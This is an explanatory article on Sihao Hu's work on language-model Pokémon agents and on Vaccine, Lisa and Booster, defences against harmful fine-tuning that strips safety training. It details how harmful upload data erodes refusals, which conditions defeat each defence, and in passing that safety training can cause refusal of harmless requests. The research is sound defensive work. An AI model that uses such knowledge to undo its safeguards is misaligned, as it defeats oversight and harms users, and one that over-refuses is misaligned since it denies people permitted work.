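# Sihao Hu's research on defending language models against harmful fine-tuning

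## Sihao Hu's research and the problem of harmful fine-tuning

Sihao Hu is a computer scientist who has worked on fraud detection, on language models that play games, and on the safety of language models that customers adapt to their own use. Developers of large language models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, a step known as safety training or safety alignment. Some developers also run a fine-tuning service. A customer uploads data, and the developer trains an existing model further on it to adapt the model to the customer's task, then hosts the result. If the data includes harmful examples, fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training. Researchers call this harmful fine-tuning.

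From 2024, Hu worked with Tiansheng Huang, Ling Liu and other members of Liu's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) on a series of papers about harmful fine-tuning. The group proposed several causes of the damage and based a defence on each: Vaccine, Lisa and Booster.

### Career and authorship

Hu's undated homepage lists a degree from Zhejiang University, a job as an algorithm engineer at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in 2020 and 2021, and a research post at the National University of Singapore in 2022. Hu joined Georgia Tech in September 2022 and was still a PhD student there in early 2024, the date of the newest papers on the homepage.

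Sihao Hu's early papers mostly concern fraud and online recommendation, according to the *Sihao Hu* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography (page last updated in April 2025). Hu and co-authors detected fraud in a deposit-free leasing service, predicted which cryptocurrency a pump-and-dump scheme would target, and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to find fraud on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2023 Hu began using large language models to look for vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

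Huang is the first author and Hu the second on Vaccine, Lisa, Booster and the group's survey of harmful fine-tuning, so the claims in those papers are the joint work of all their authors. Hu is not an author of Antidote, a defence that repairs a model after fine-tuning. Huang wrote that paper with Liu and three collaborators from an internship at Dolby Laboratories.

### Language models that play games

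Hu led the group's work on games. In *PokéLLMon*, Hu, Huang and Liu (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to Pokémon Showdown, a website where people fight turn-based Pokémon battles. Each player has six creatures drawn at random from a pool of more than 1,000. Every turn, a player either uses one of the active creature's four moves or switches to another creature. Creatures and attacks have types, such as fire, water or grass, and an attack does double, normal, half or no damage depending on its type and the target's. A program translates the state of the battle into text, and the model replies with an action.

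Without further help, GPT-4 won 26% of 100 battles against a rule-based bot, while human players on the site won about 60% of theirs against the same bot. Many of its mistakes were hallucinations in which it asserted type advantages that do not exist or reversed real ones, so it might send a grass creature out to face a fire creature. When the researchers quizzed it on all 324 pairings of attacking and defending types, it classified more than 80% correctly, but a single battle requires many such comparisons, and a wrong one can lose a creature.

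PokéLLMon adds feedback from earlier turns, looked-up knowledge and a consistency check. The feedback is meant to stop the agent from repeating errors. In one battle, the agent kept using a water attack on an opponent whose special ability cancels water damage, because the text it received didn't show that the attack had failed. PokéLLMon therefore writes the outcome of recent actions into the prompt: how much health each side lost, whether an attack was effective, which creature moved first, and any side effects. Hu and colleagues call this in-context reinforcement learning, although the model's weights stay fixed. The win rate against the bot rose to 36%.

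Feedback comes only after a mistake, which may be too late, so the agent also looks up facts before it acts, a method called knowledge-augmented generation. It adds to the prompt the type strengths and weaknesses of the creatures in play, and the effects of their moves and abilities from a Pokémon encyclopaedia. Type information alone raised the win rate from 36% to 55%, effect descriptions alone raised it to 40%, and both together raised it to 58%.

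The consistency check was a response to an unexpected failure of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This often helps with hard problems, but here it lowered the win rate from 58% to 54%. Against a strong opponent, the model would describe the danger at length and then switch creatures several turns in a row, which gave the opponent free turns to grow stronger. Hu and his coauthors call this "panic switching", though the term describes a pattern in the output and isn't evidence of fear. PokéLLMon instead generates an action three times independently and takes the most common one. The share of switches that came straight after another switch fell from 6.2% to 2.0%, and the win rate rose to 64%. With only 100 battles per version, the gain from 58% to 64% could be chance, but the climb from 26% to 58% is much too large for that.

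The agent then played against people, winning 49% of 105 battles on the site's ranked public ladder over two days in January 2024. It also won 56% of 50 matches against one invited player, who had over 15 years of experience and whom the authors took to represent average ability. Based on these results, they described PokéLLMon as the first language-model agent to reach human parity in a tactical battle game.

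The agent's 49% win rate on the ladder rules out only very poor play. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that the ladder matches players of similar strength, so anyone who is not well below human level should win about half the time. Showing where the agent ranks among human players would take a skill rating, which Hu and colleagues did not report.

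The PokéLLMon paper describes how people beat the agent. Sixteen of the ladder opponents used attrition, repeatedly healing a well-defended creature while the agent wore itself out, and PokéLLMon won only three of those battles. It won 54% of the other 89. Breaking such a defence takes several turns of preparation, and the agent kept no plan from one turn to the next. Experienced players could also bait it by sending out a creature weak to a certain attack and then swapping in one that was immune, because the agent did not try to predict its opponent's next action.

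A later system, *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025), combines a language model with minimax search, a classic method that picks the move with the best result assuming the opponent replies as well as possible. Searching a whole Pokémon battle is infeasible because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with each turn. PokéChamp narrows the search by using the language model to propose a few sensible moves, predict the opponent's likely replies, and evaluate the position a few turns later. It won 76% of its battles against PokéLLMon. A version running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, still won 64% against PokéLLMon running on the much stronger GPT-4o, which suggests that the search is the main source of the gain. Karten and colleagues also estimated that PokéChamp ranks between the top 30% and the top 10% of human players. Although PokéLLMon's results have been surpassed,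 later work still uses looked-up knowledge as it did. *Porimon*, a Pokémon agent from September 2026, cites PokéLLMon and includes knowledge-augmented generation in its subtitle.

Hu is also first author of a survey of game agents built on language models. The group first posted it in April 2024 and has since revised it. *ACM Computing Surveys* had accepted it by May 2026, according to *awesome-LLM-game-agent-papers*, git-disl's running list of papers in the field. The latest version describes a single agent by its memory, its reasoning, and the interfaces through which it perceives the game and acts. PokéLLMon fits this scheme. Its log of past turns is a memory, its vote among three candidate actions is part of reasoning, and the program that turns battles into text is an interface. For groups of agents, the survey adds communication protocols and forms of organisation, which determine how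 agents coordinate and divide up roles. It also relates six genres of game to what each mostly demands of an agent. Action games need fast control, for example, while sandbox games, which set no fixed objective, need an agent that can form its own goals.

### The two stages of a fine-tuning service

Unlike PokéLLMon, which changes only what a model reads, fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can overwrite what it learned earlier, including when to refuse. Several research groups showed this in 2023. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) credit the finding to concurrent papers from that year by Yang et al., Qi et al., Lermen et al. and Zhan et al., and to two more, by Chen et al. and Yi et al., which they date to 2024. The Georgia Tech group's contribution was to look for causes and defences.

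The Vaccine paper divides model customisation into two stages. In the first, the provider trains a pre-trained model for safety on a dataset that pairs harmful questions with safe answers. In the second, a user uploads a set of questions and answers, and the provider fine-tunes the model on them. The provider then hosts the finished model and serves its answers.

The user controls only the uploaded data, but can still do damage because fine-tuning pushes the model towards whatever answers the data contains. The paper expresses the threat as a harmful ratio, *p*, which is the fraction of uploaded examples that are harmful. The rest are ordinary examples of the user's task. With 1,000 examples and a ratio of 10%, the model trains on 100 harmful answers and 900 harmless ones.

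The provider controls nearly everything else: the safety dataset, the training method in both stages, and the hosting. It doesn't know the user's data in advance, because safety training ends before any user arrives. It can change the first stage, as Vaccine and Booster do, and do the extra work once for all its customers. Or it can change the second stage, as Lisa does, where it can see the user's data but has to repeat the extra work for every request.

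Harmful examples in a fine-tuning dataset change a model's weights in the same way whether or not someone put them there on purpose. An attacker might slip them into an ordinary dataset to get a model that will answer dangerous questions. A company might include them by accident if it uploads old customer conversations that nobody has checked. In either case, the provider may be liable for what the model then produces.

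Huang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to filter every harmful example out of the uploads. They also argue that uploads with a very high share of harmful examples will be rarer in practice, because ordinary screening can detect them more easily. If so, a defence matters most when that share is small.

### Measuring the damage

The group's experiments use two measurements. The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to unseen harmful questions that a classifier marks as unsafe. Fine-tune accuracy is the percentage of test questions from the user's own task that the fine-tuned model gets right. In the Vaccine experiments, each measurement normally uses 500 test questions.

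In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked for the scariest way to discipline a pet dog. The model had been given ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned on data that included harmful examples. It recommended a shock collar, and the classifier labelled the answer animal abuse. The harmful score therefore gives fairly mild bad advice the same weight as answers that could do serious harm.

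A defence has a goal for each measurement. Resistance means that the harmful score stays low after fine-tuning on partly harmful data, and stability means that the model still learns the user's task. Either is easy to achieve alone. A provider could ensure resistance by refusing to fine-tune models, but it would then have no fine-tuning service to sell. Fine-tuning with no defence would satisfy customers but leave the models unsafe.

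The Vaccine paper shows why both numbers are necessary. In one test, the researchers added strong random noise to the model during safety training. The harmful score after fine-tuning dropped to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50%. The noise had damaged the model so badly that it produced few answers a classifier would label unsafe. Elastic weight consolidation, an older method that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier training, is a less extreme case. It held the harmful score at 50.6 whatever the share of harmful data, but when that share was 20%, accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 94.2% without the method.

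The problem is clearest under standard training, which uses supervised fine-tuning in both stages and no added defence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 examples and varied how many were harmful. The user task was SST2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. For comparison, they put a copy with no safety training through the same fine-tuning.

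| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, no safety training | Harmful score, standard training | Fine-tune accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 48.6 | 94.2 |
| 1% | 65.6 | 49.8 | 94.4 |
| 5% | 81.0 | 52.6 | 94.8 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 55.2 | 94.4 |
| 20% | 79.2 | 60.0 | 94.2 |

Under standard training, the harmful score rises from 48.6 to 60.0 as the harmful ratio increases from 0 to 20%, which means 300 unsafe answers out of 500 instead of 243. Accuracy barely changes, so a provider that tested only whether the model had learned to classify film reviews would not notice the problem, and neither would a customer who had uploaded the harmful examples by accident.

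The amount of fine-tuning data matters as well as the proportion that is harmful. When the researchers held the harmful ratio at 5% and raised the number of examples from 500 to 2,500, the harmful score under standard training rose from 49.6 to 61.4. Accuracy, the customer's measure of the model, also rose, from 93.0% to 95.8%.

Safety training offers some protection. Ten harmful examples in a thousand raised the harmful score of a model without safety training from 34.2 to 65.6. At the same ratio, the safety-trained model's score rose by 1.2 points, or six answers out of 500, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The damage to the safety-trained model increases gradually as the harmful share grows.

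Even with no harmful data, the classifier marked nearly half of the safety-trained model's answers as unsafe, a higher share than for the copy without safety training. Huang and colleagues call this result counter-intuitive. They also found that clean user data did little to break the safety training in the datasets they tried, which suggests that the training was weak to begin with. They had started from the pre-trained version of Llama2-7B and used only supervised fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that developers of commercial chatbots commonly add. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether harmful data makes a model less safe than of how often a commercial chatbot would give unsafe answers after the same treatment.

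The safe answers for safety training, the harmful examples in the user's data and the harmful test questions also all come from one source, BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers labelled for safety. The classifier comes from the creators of that collection. Sharing a source allows a clean comparison between methods, but it also means that both the attack and the safety training closely resemble the test. A real user's harmful data might look quite different from anything in the provider's safety dataset.

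## How safety training is forgotten: Vaccine and Lisa

A neural network trained on one task and then another often forgets the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Vaccine and Lisa treat harmful fine-tuning as a case of this problem, where the user's data makes a model forget its safety training. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues argue that older remedies do not suit a fine-tuning service. Some add a lot of computation to every fine-tuning request, and others need the user's data during safety training, before the user has sent it.

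### Embedding drift

A language model passes its input through layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, that represents the input. Huang and colleagues ran the safety dataset through a model before and after fine-tuning and measured the embedding drift, which is the distance between the two sets of embeddings.

Fine-tuning inevitably causes some drift. A layer that multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W* outputs *Wx*. Fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ*W*, so the output becomes *Wx* + Δ*Wx*, and the second term is the drift. The further claim that drift is what breaks the safety training needs evidence.

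The evidence is that drift, the loss on the safety data and the harmful score all rose as the harmful ratio increased. Under standard training, the first two also began to rise at similar points in fine-tuning, drift at about step 1,000 and the loss at about step 1,500. Huang and colleagues suggest that the shifted embeddings no longer carry the right information about the input. The evidence is a correlation, and drift and forgetting could both be side effects of the same weight changes. The paper's introduction calls drift the cause of the damage, but its analysis calls this a conjecture.

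A later experiment counts against the stronger claim. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmful examples while tightly limiting its embedding drift. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed at about 35, but the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Learning a harmless task caused more drift. A model can therefore lose its safety training with little drift, and large drift is not in itself a sign of damage. Drift might still contribute to the loss in ordinary fine-tuning, where it is not limited.

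### How Vaccine works

Vaccine changes only the safety training. It deliberately disturbs the model's embeddings and trains the model to give safe answers anyway, so that later drift should do less harm. The objective is a min-max problem:

min over *w* of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of (1/*N*) Σᵢ loss(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*; *w*, ε) ]

*w* stands for the model's weights, and *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the harmful question and safe answer in the *i*-th of *N* safety examples. The perturbation ε is a set of changes to the layers' outputs, and ρ limits their total size. The inner part finds the perturbation that most raises the loss on the safety data. The outer part finds weights that keep the loss low despite it.

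Vaccine solves the inner part approximately. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the gradient times the change, added up over all layers. The worst perturbation of a given size then points along the gradient and uses the whole allowance. If *gₗ* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer *l*, the perturbation for that layer is:

εₗ = ρ × *gₗ* / ‖(*g₁*, …, *g_L*)‖

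The denominator is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together, so layers that affect the loss more receive larger perturbations. Each training step has two passes:

1. The first pass runs a batch of safety data through the model and computes the gradient at every layer, which gives the perturbations.
2. The second pass runs the same batch with the perturbations added to the layers' outputs, then updates the weights to lower the resulting loss.

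Suppose a model has two layers with one output each, the gradients are 3 and 4, and ρ is 2. The combined length of the gradients is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The perturbations are 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6, and their combined length is 2, the limit set by ρ. They raise the loss by an estimated 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. Applying a perturbation of 2 to the second layer alone would raise it by only an estimated 2 × 4 = 8.

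### Tests of Vaccine

The main test used Llama2-7B, the SST2 sentiment task and 1,000 user examples. With 5% harmful data, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6 to 42.8, or 49 fewer unsafe answers out of 500, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. The benefit shrank as the share of harmful data grew. Vaccine lowered the score from 55.2 to 48.2 at 10% and from 60.0 to 56.6 at 20%, and the latter difference is small enough to be chance.

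Varying ρ gave more direct evidence about forgetting. With a negligible perturbation (ρ = 0.01), the loss on the safety data rose from 0.0040 at the start of fine-tuning to 0.0437 at the end. With ρ = 10, it rose only from 0.0077 to 0.0089, so the stronger perturbation made the safety data harder to fit but also harder to forget. The stronger perturbation also reduced the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2 and accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists sensitivity to ρ as a weakness, since a badly chosen value can make the defence fail or the training unstable.

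The direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size. Random noise strong enough to lower the harmful score to 53.6 cut accuracy to 69.6%, whereas Vaccine with ρ = 2 lowered the score to 49.0 with 93.6% accuracy. No level of random noise beat Vaccine on both measures.

A low harmful score does not always mean that the model refuses. When asked how to play Russian roulette, the Vaccine model advised downloading the game from "the Russian developer's website", and the classifier marked the answer harmless. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine with Booster and suggest that perturbing embeddings mainly makes answers less harmful and does less to preserve explicit refusals. They used only ten prompts and one run per configuration, so this is weak evidence at best.

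Huang and colleagues also tried other models and tasks, but those results may come from an easier test than they reported. Although they label the tables as using their default setting of 10% harmful data, the SST2 figures for Vaccine, a harmful score of 42.8 and an accuracy of 93.0%, match the main test at 5%. On AGNEWS, a news classification task, Vaccine's harmful score is 41.6 in these tables but 47.8 in another table whose SST2 figures do match the 10% test.

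The second pass roughly doubles the time for safety training, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama2-7B, but adds little memory. A faster variant, Accelerated Vaccine, applies the perturbation only at regular intervals. With a perturbation every 100 steps, the harmful score was 51.0, compared with 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for standard training, and training took 2% longer than standard training. With one every 10,000 steps, the score was still only 53.2. Under the paper's stated settings, safety training lasts about 20,000 steps, so that version would have perturbed the model only twice. It's hard to see how two steps could account for most of the benefit, and chance may explain part of the gap with standard training.

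### Targeted Vaccine

*Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Huang co-wrote but Hu did not, tested whether every layer needs a perturbation. The experiments perturbed only the first layers of Llama2-7B, varying the number. Perturbing about 20 layers gave a harmful score of 14.60, while perturbing all 32 gave 23.75. The last layers also had small gradients on harmful data, which suggested that layers could be chosen by gradient size instead of by trying every combination.

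Their method, T-Vaccine, measures the size of each layer's gradient on a batch of harmful questions and answers. At each step, it picks layers at random (eight by default), with probabilities proportional to those sizes, and perturbs and trains only those layers. Averaged over harmful ratios from 0 to 40%, the harmful score was 39.49 for standard training, 27.95 for Vaccine and 19.76 for T-Vaccine. Peak memory use fell from Vaccine's 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. Unlike Vaccine, T-Vaccine needs a harmful dataset during safety training.

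In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the standard model's harmful score was 1.0 when the upload contained no harmful data, compared with 48.6 in the Vaccine paper. They used an enriched safety dataset, which probably explains much of the difference. Harmful scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model and task.

### Excess drift and Lisa

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) leaves safety training unchanged and modifies the user's fine-tuning, on the idea that a model should forget less if fine-tuning keeps returning to the safety data. The aim is to minimise the sum of the loss on the safety data and the loss on the user's data. The paper's first method, bi-state optimisation, alternates between a number of steps on the safety data and a number of steps on the user's data.

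This works best when the provider trains for many steps on safety data. With 5,000 user examples, 10% of them harmful, standard training gave a harmful score of 51.6. Alternating 500 steps on each dataset lowered it to 46.0. With 900 safety steps for every 100 user steps, the score was 37.3. Reversing that ratio takes less computation on safety data, but the score was 48.4.

The proposed explanation is excess drift in the model's weights, rather than its embeddings. During a long stretch on the user's data, the weights may move so far towards the user's task that a short return to the safety data cannot bring them back. The researchers measured how far the weights moved between switches. The split with 900 safety steps had the least drift and the lowest loss on the safety data, but it also trained mostly on that data, so the comparison cannot show that less drift caused the lower loss. The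 researchers present this explanation as a conjecture, as they did with embedding drift.

Lisa, short for "lazy safety alignment", adds a proximal term, a penalty for moving away from the last switching point. Each cycle solves two problems in turn:

Safety state: *w̃ₜ₊₁* = the *w* that minimises *f*(*w*) + (ρ/2)‖*w* − *wₜ*‖²

User state: *wₜ₊₁* = the *w* that minimises *h*(*w*) + (ρ/2)‖*w* − *w̃ₜ₊₁*‖²

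Here ρ is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the ρ in Vaccine.

A model with a single weight, *w*, shows the effect. Let the safety loss be *w*²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the user loss be (*w* − 10)²/2, which is lowest at 10. Their sum is lowest at 5. Suppose each state exactly minimizes its loss plus any penalty. With no penalty, the weight jumps between 0 and 10 forever, and each state undoes the other's training. With ρ = 1, each state moves the weight halfway to that state's own optimum. Starting from 0, the user state moves it to 5, the safety state back to 2.5, and the user state to 6.25, until it eventually alternates between 3.33 and 6.67. With ρ = 9, it settles into alternating between 4.74 and 5.26, close to the joint optimum. The stronger penalty also slows training, since the first user state moves the weight only from 0 to 1. If training stops early, the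 model may not have learned the user's task.

Huang and colleagues also prove that Lisa converges if several conditions hold. The two losses must be bounded below and smooth, and the penalty ρ must exceed *L*, a bound on how quickly their gradients can change. The combined objective must satisfy the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a condition on its shape near points where the gradient is zero. Some subsequence of the weights must converge. Training must also solve each state's optimization problem exactly, which real training does not do because it takes a limited number of steps on random batches.

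The conclusion is also too weak to guarantee that the finished model is the best compromise between safety and the user's task. The theorem shows that the gradient of the safety loss at one switching point plus the gradient of the user loss at the next approaches zero. In the example with ρ = 9, those gradients are 4.74 and −4.74, which cancel although neither point is the joint optimum. With no penalty, the weight jumps between 0 and 10, where both gradients are zero, so their sum is zero as well.

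### Tests of Lisa

The main experiment again used Llama2-7B and SST2, but with 5,000 user examples instead of 1,000. Both Lisa and alternation alone took 100 safety steps for every 900 user steps. The averages cover harmful ratios of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%.

| Method | Harmful score, no harmful data | Harmful score, 10% harmful data | Average harmful score | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
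| Standard training | 34.6 | 51.6 | 48.28 | 95.32 |
| Vaccine | 26.6 | 52.7 | 46.86 | 94.47 |
| Alternation alone | 34.3 | 49.0 | 46.12 | 95.18 |
| Lisa | 34.9 | 40.2 | 39.58 | 94.75 |
| Vaccine with Lisa | 27.9 | 32.3 | 32.86 | 93.97 |

Alternation alone helped little, and VLGuard, a simpler method that mixes safety examples into the user's data, did better, with an average harmful score of 43.28. Most of Lisa's gain came from the penalty. In a separate test with the 100/900 split fixed, raising ρ from 0 to 1 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 49.0 to 40.9 to 36.3, while accuracy fell by less than one point.

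This is better evidence for excess drift than the comparison of splits, but the penalty also keeps the model close to its safety-trained starting point. With the penalty and no safety data, the average harmful score was even lower, at 32.46, though accuracy dropped to 87.02%. Staying close does not guarantee safety. When Lu and colleagues limited how far a model's weights could move during training on harmful data, its harmful score rose from 8 to 73 between steps 60 and 600, while the distance barely changed. They tested only the distance limit, whereas Lisa also returns to training on the safety data.

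The main objection to Vaccine comes from the same group's Lisa experiments. With 10% harmful data, Vaccine did no better than standard training, scoring 52.7 against 51.6 (lower is better). Its average across the tests was slightly lower only because of the test with no harmful data. The number of user examples explains much of the contrast with the earlier results. At the same harmful ratio but with 1,000 examples, Vaccine scored 34.6 and standard training 44.7. The gap narrowed as the number of examples grew and was gone by 5,000. More examples mean more harmful answers and more training steps, and Vaccine acts only before fine-tuning begins. *Antibody* (2026), another defence paper, likewise describes protection from the first stage as needing little compute but static.

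For small uploads, though, Vaccine did about as well as Lisa. With 1,000 examples, Lisa's harmful score was 34.8, almost the same as Vaccine's, but its accuracy was 91.28%, compared with Vaccine's 93.58%.

The two defences also work well together, because Vaccine acts before fine-tuning and Lisa acts during it. At 10% harmful data, Vaccine gave no benefit alone, but adding it to Lisa lowered the score from 40.2 to 32.3. This may be because Vaccine provides a safer starting point and Lisa keeps the model near it.

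Lisa's effect on the user's task was mixed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered Llama2-7B's harmful score from 52.3 to 36.8 but also lowered its accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%. Accuracy fell from 6.6% to 2.4% for the smaller OPT-2.7B and rose from 24.3% to 28.0% for Mistral-7B.

For each fine-tuning request, Lisa takes 8.3% longer than standard training with the same number of steps and uses 3.14 GB more memory.

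These are 2024 results on models with at most seven billion parameters. Lu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival defence, later compared both methods on the newer Llama3.1-8B, fine-tuning it on SST2 with 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The harmful score was 67.8 with standard training, 61.4 with Vaccine and 52.5 with Lisa, so even with Lisa, more than half of the model's answers to harmful questions were unsafe.

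## How harmful answers are learned: Booster

Vaccine and Lisa are designed to keep a model from forgetting its safe answers. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses what the model learns from harmful answers. Huang and colleagues presented the work orally at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

### Harmful perturbation

Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of user data. A step on a harmful batch makes harmful answers more likely, and Huang and colleagues call this a harmful perturbation. The concept describes how a model learns harmful answers, unlike embedding drift, the idea behind Vaccine, which describes how it loses safe ones.

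The researchers fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B separately on harmful data and on SST2 film reviews. They tracked the harmful loss, the model's loss on harmful questions paired with harmful answers. A low harmful loss means the model gives those answers a high probability. Training on harmful data sharply reduced this loss, both on the training examples and on harmful examples the model had never seen, and raised the harmful score. Training on SST2 raised the harmful loss slightly and hardly changed the harmful score.

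The drop on unseen examples is the informative result because it means the model was doing more than memorising particular answers. But the experiment explains little about what breaks safety training. The paper calls harmful perturbation the "root reason" for a successful attack, but a training step on harmful data is designed to make harmful answers more likely, so the result was almost inevitable. The experiment is mainly useful for identifying how fast the harmful loss falls as something a provider can try to control in advance.

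### How Booster works

Like Vaccine, Booster changes only the safety training, but it needs a harmful dataset as well as a safety dataset. Its objective is:

min over *w* of *f*(*w*) + λ [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − α∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖) ]

Here *f* is the loss on the safety dataset and *h* is the loss on the harmful dataset. The fraction is the gradient of *h* scaled to length 1, so the second *h* is the harmful loss after one simulated harmful step of length α. The bracket is how much that step would reduce the harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises this reduction. By default, λ is 5 and α is 0.1.

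Suppose a model has one weight, the harmful loss is *w*², and the step size α is 0.1. At *w* = 3, a step moves the weight to 2.9 and reduces the loss by 0.59, from 9 to 8.41. At *w* = 1, a step reduces the loss by 0.19, from 1 to 0.81. The penalty is smaller at *w* = 1, where the curve is flatter. For any small step, the reduction is roughly α times the length of the gradient (0.6 and 0.2 in this example), so Booster in effect steers training toward weights where harmful data produces small gradients.

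The flatter region in this example also has a lower harmful loss. The penalty alone would pull the weight towards 0, where the model reproduces the harmful answers perfectly, so the safety loss *f* has to prevent that.

Each training step computes three gradients:

1. The gradient of *f* on a batch of safety data.
2. The gradient of *h* on a batch of harmful data.
3. The gradient of *h* on the same harmful batch, after the simulated step.

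The weights then move against this combination:

∇*f*(*w*) + λ [ ∇*h*(*w*) − ∇*h*(*w* − α∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖) ]

For a model with more than one weight, this only approximates the gradient of the objective. A change in the weights also changes the direction of the simulated step, and the exact formula multiplies the third gradient by a matrix that accounts for this. The matrix contains second derivatives of the harmful loss, which take a lot of computation for a large model. Booster leaves the matrix out, which Huang (2025) described in the slides for the ICLR talk as treating it as approximately 1. With a single weight, the exact and simplified gradients are equal, because the step can only go up or down. In the example at *w* = 3, both gradients of the penalty are 6 − 5.8 = 0.2.

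### Slower learning from a lower start

Booster slows the learning of harmful answers without erasing the model's existing knowledge. Over 10,000 steps of standard safety training, the harmful loss rose from 1.582 to 3.920. With Booster, it rose only to 1.736, so harmful answers were more probable at the start of fine-tuning than they were after standard training. When the researchers then fine-tuned both models on data that was 10% harmful, the standard model's harmful loss fell sharply, while the Booster model's declined slowly. After 2,000 steps, the standard model's loss was well below the Booster model's.

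Huang calls the low starting point a "strange phenomenon". The paper conjectures that safety training normally makes harmful answers less likely as a side effect, and that the penalty weakens this effect. A simpler possibility, suggested by the one-weight example, is that the penalty itself pulls the weights towards a low harmful loss.

A low harmful loss does not make the model unsafe immediately, because safe answers are still far more probable. Booster's final loss on the safety data was 0.0194. If this and the harmful loss are both averages per token (a word or piece of a word), the typical token has a probability of about 98% in a safe answer and 18% in a harmful one. In a separate test on Google's Gemma2-9B before any fine-tuning, the harmful score was 0.7 with Booster and 1.5 with standard training. But further training can close the gap. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025)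 describe defences that "vaccinate" a model in advance as fragile, since a few fine-tuning steps can still teach it harmful knowledge.

Two rival methods raise the harmful loss instead. RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Representation Noising*, raises it directly and also pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates full 64-step attacks. When the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, it trains the model so that its predictions on the harmful text are as uncertain as possible after the attack. Huang and colleagues tried a term like TAR's that maximised the harmful loss after the simulated step, but the loss exploded and the model ended up repeating a single word.

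### Tests of Booster

The main test used Llama2-7B and SST2, with 1,000 harmful test questions. The table shows harmful scores, for 1,000 user examples unless stated otherwise.

| Method | No harmful data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 10% harmful, 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.3 | 33.7 | 61.7 | 75.3 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 32.1 | 55.5 | 73.1 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 28.3 | 55.2 | 73.8 |
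| Lisa | 0.9 | 23.7 | 39.1 | 51.5 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 50.9 |

When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, Booster cut the number of unsafe answers from 337 to 83, and accuracy was unchanged at about 93%. With no harmful data, Booster's accuracy was 92.89%, compared with 81.54% for standard safety training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the standard training had taught the model to refuse harmless requests too.

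The protection wears off as fine-tuning gets longer. With 2,500 examples, half of the Booster model's answers were unsafe, and its lead over Lisa had disappeared. Under the paper's settings, 1,000 examples take 2,000 training steps and 2,500 examples take 5,000, so a model that learns harmful answers slowly has more time to learn them.

The length of fine-tuning may also explain Booster's worst result, on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Booster lowered the harmful score only from 40.7 to 36.7, while Lisa lowered it to 14.3. The researchers used just 700 examples but went through them 100 times, or about 7,000 steps. *Antibody* likewise reports that Booster's harmful score climbs steeply as the number of passes through the data rises from 10 to 100. Lisa keeps returning to the safety data during fine-tuning, so a longer run also means more safety training. Lisa was less accurate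 on AlpacaEval, though, at 41.35% compared with Booster's 45.19%.

Booster did well on newer models. On SST2 with 10% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score from 64.3 to 11.2 for Gemma2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 for Qwen2-7B, and accuracy changed by less than one point for both. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Booster, Lisa and Vaccine had similar harmful scores for Llama2-7B (9.5, 10.0 and 10.5), but Booster's accuracy was 18.1%, compared with 11.8% for Lisa and 13.6% for Vaccine. These GSM8K figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower scores for the same task, and its figures for standard training and RepNoise match the appendix's results for 5% harmful data instead of the stated 10%.

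### Sensitivity and cost

Booster can fail badly if the provider uses too few harmful examples in safety training. The harmful score after fine-tuning was 54.0 with 20 examples, which is worse than with no defence, and 5.1 with 50. Fifty examples are easy to collect, so this is a limitation only for a provider that doesn't know that 20 is too few.

The size of the simulated step is harder to get right. A step of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 4.7 and the default of 0.1 gave 8.3, but a step of 0.5 gave 72.4. The penalty weight λ worked well between 5 and 20, but a weight of 100 gave a harmful score of 77.2. Accuracy stayed above 92% in both failed runs, so it did not reveal the failure. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the best settings vary with the user's task, which the provider can't know during safety training. In their experiments, they used the same settings for every task.

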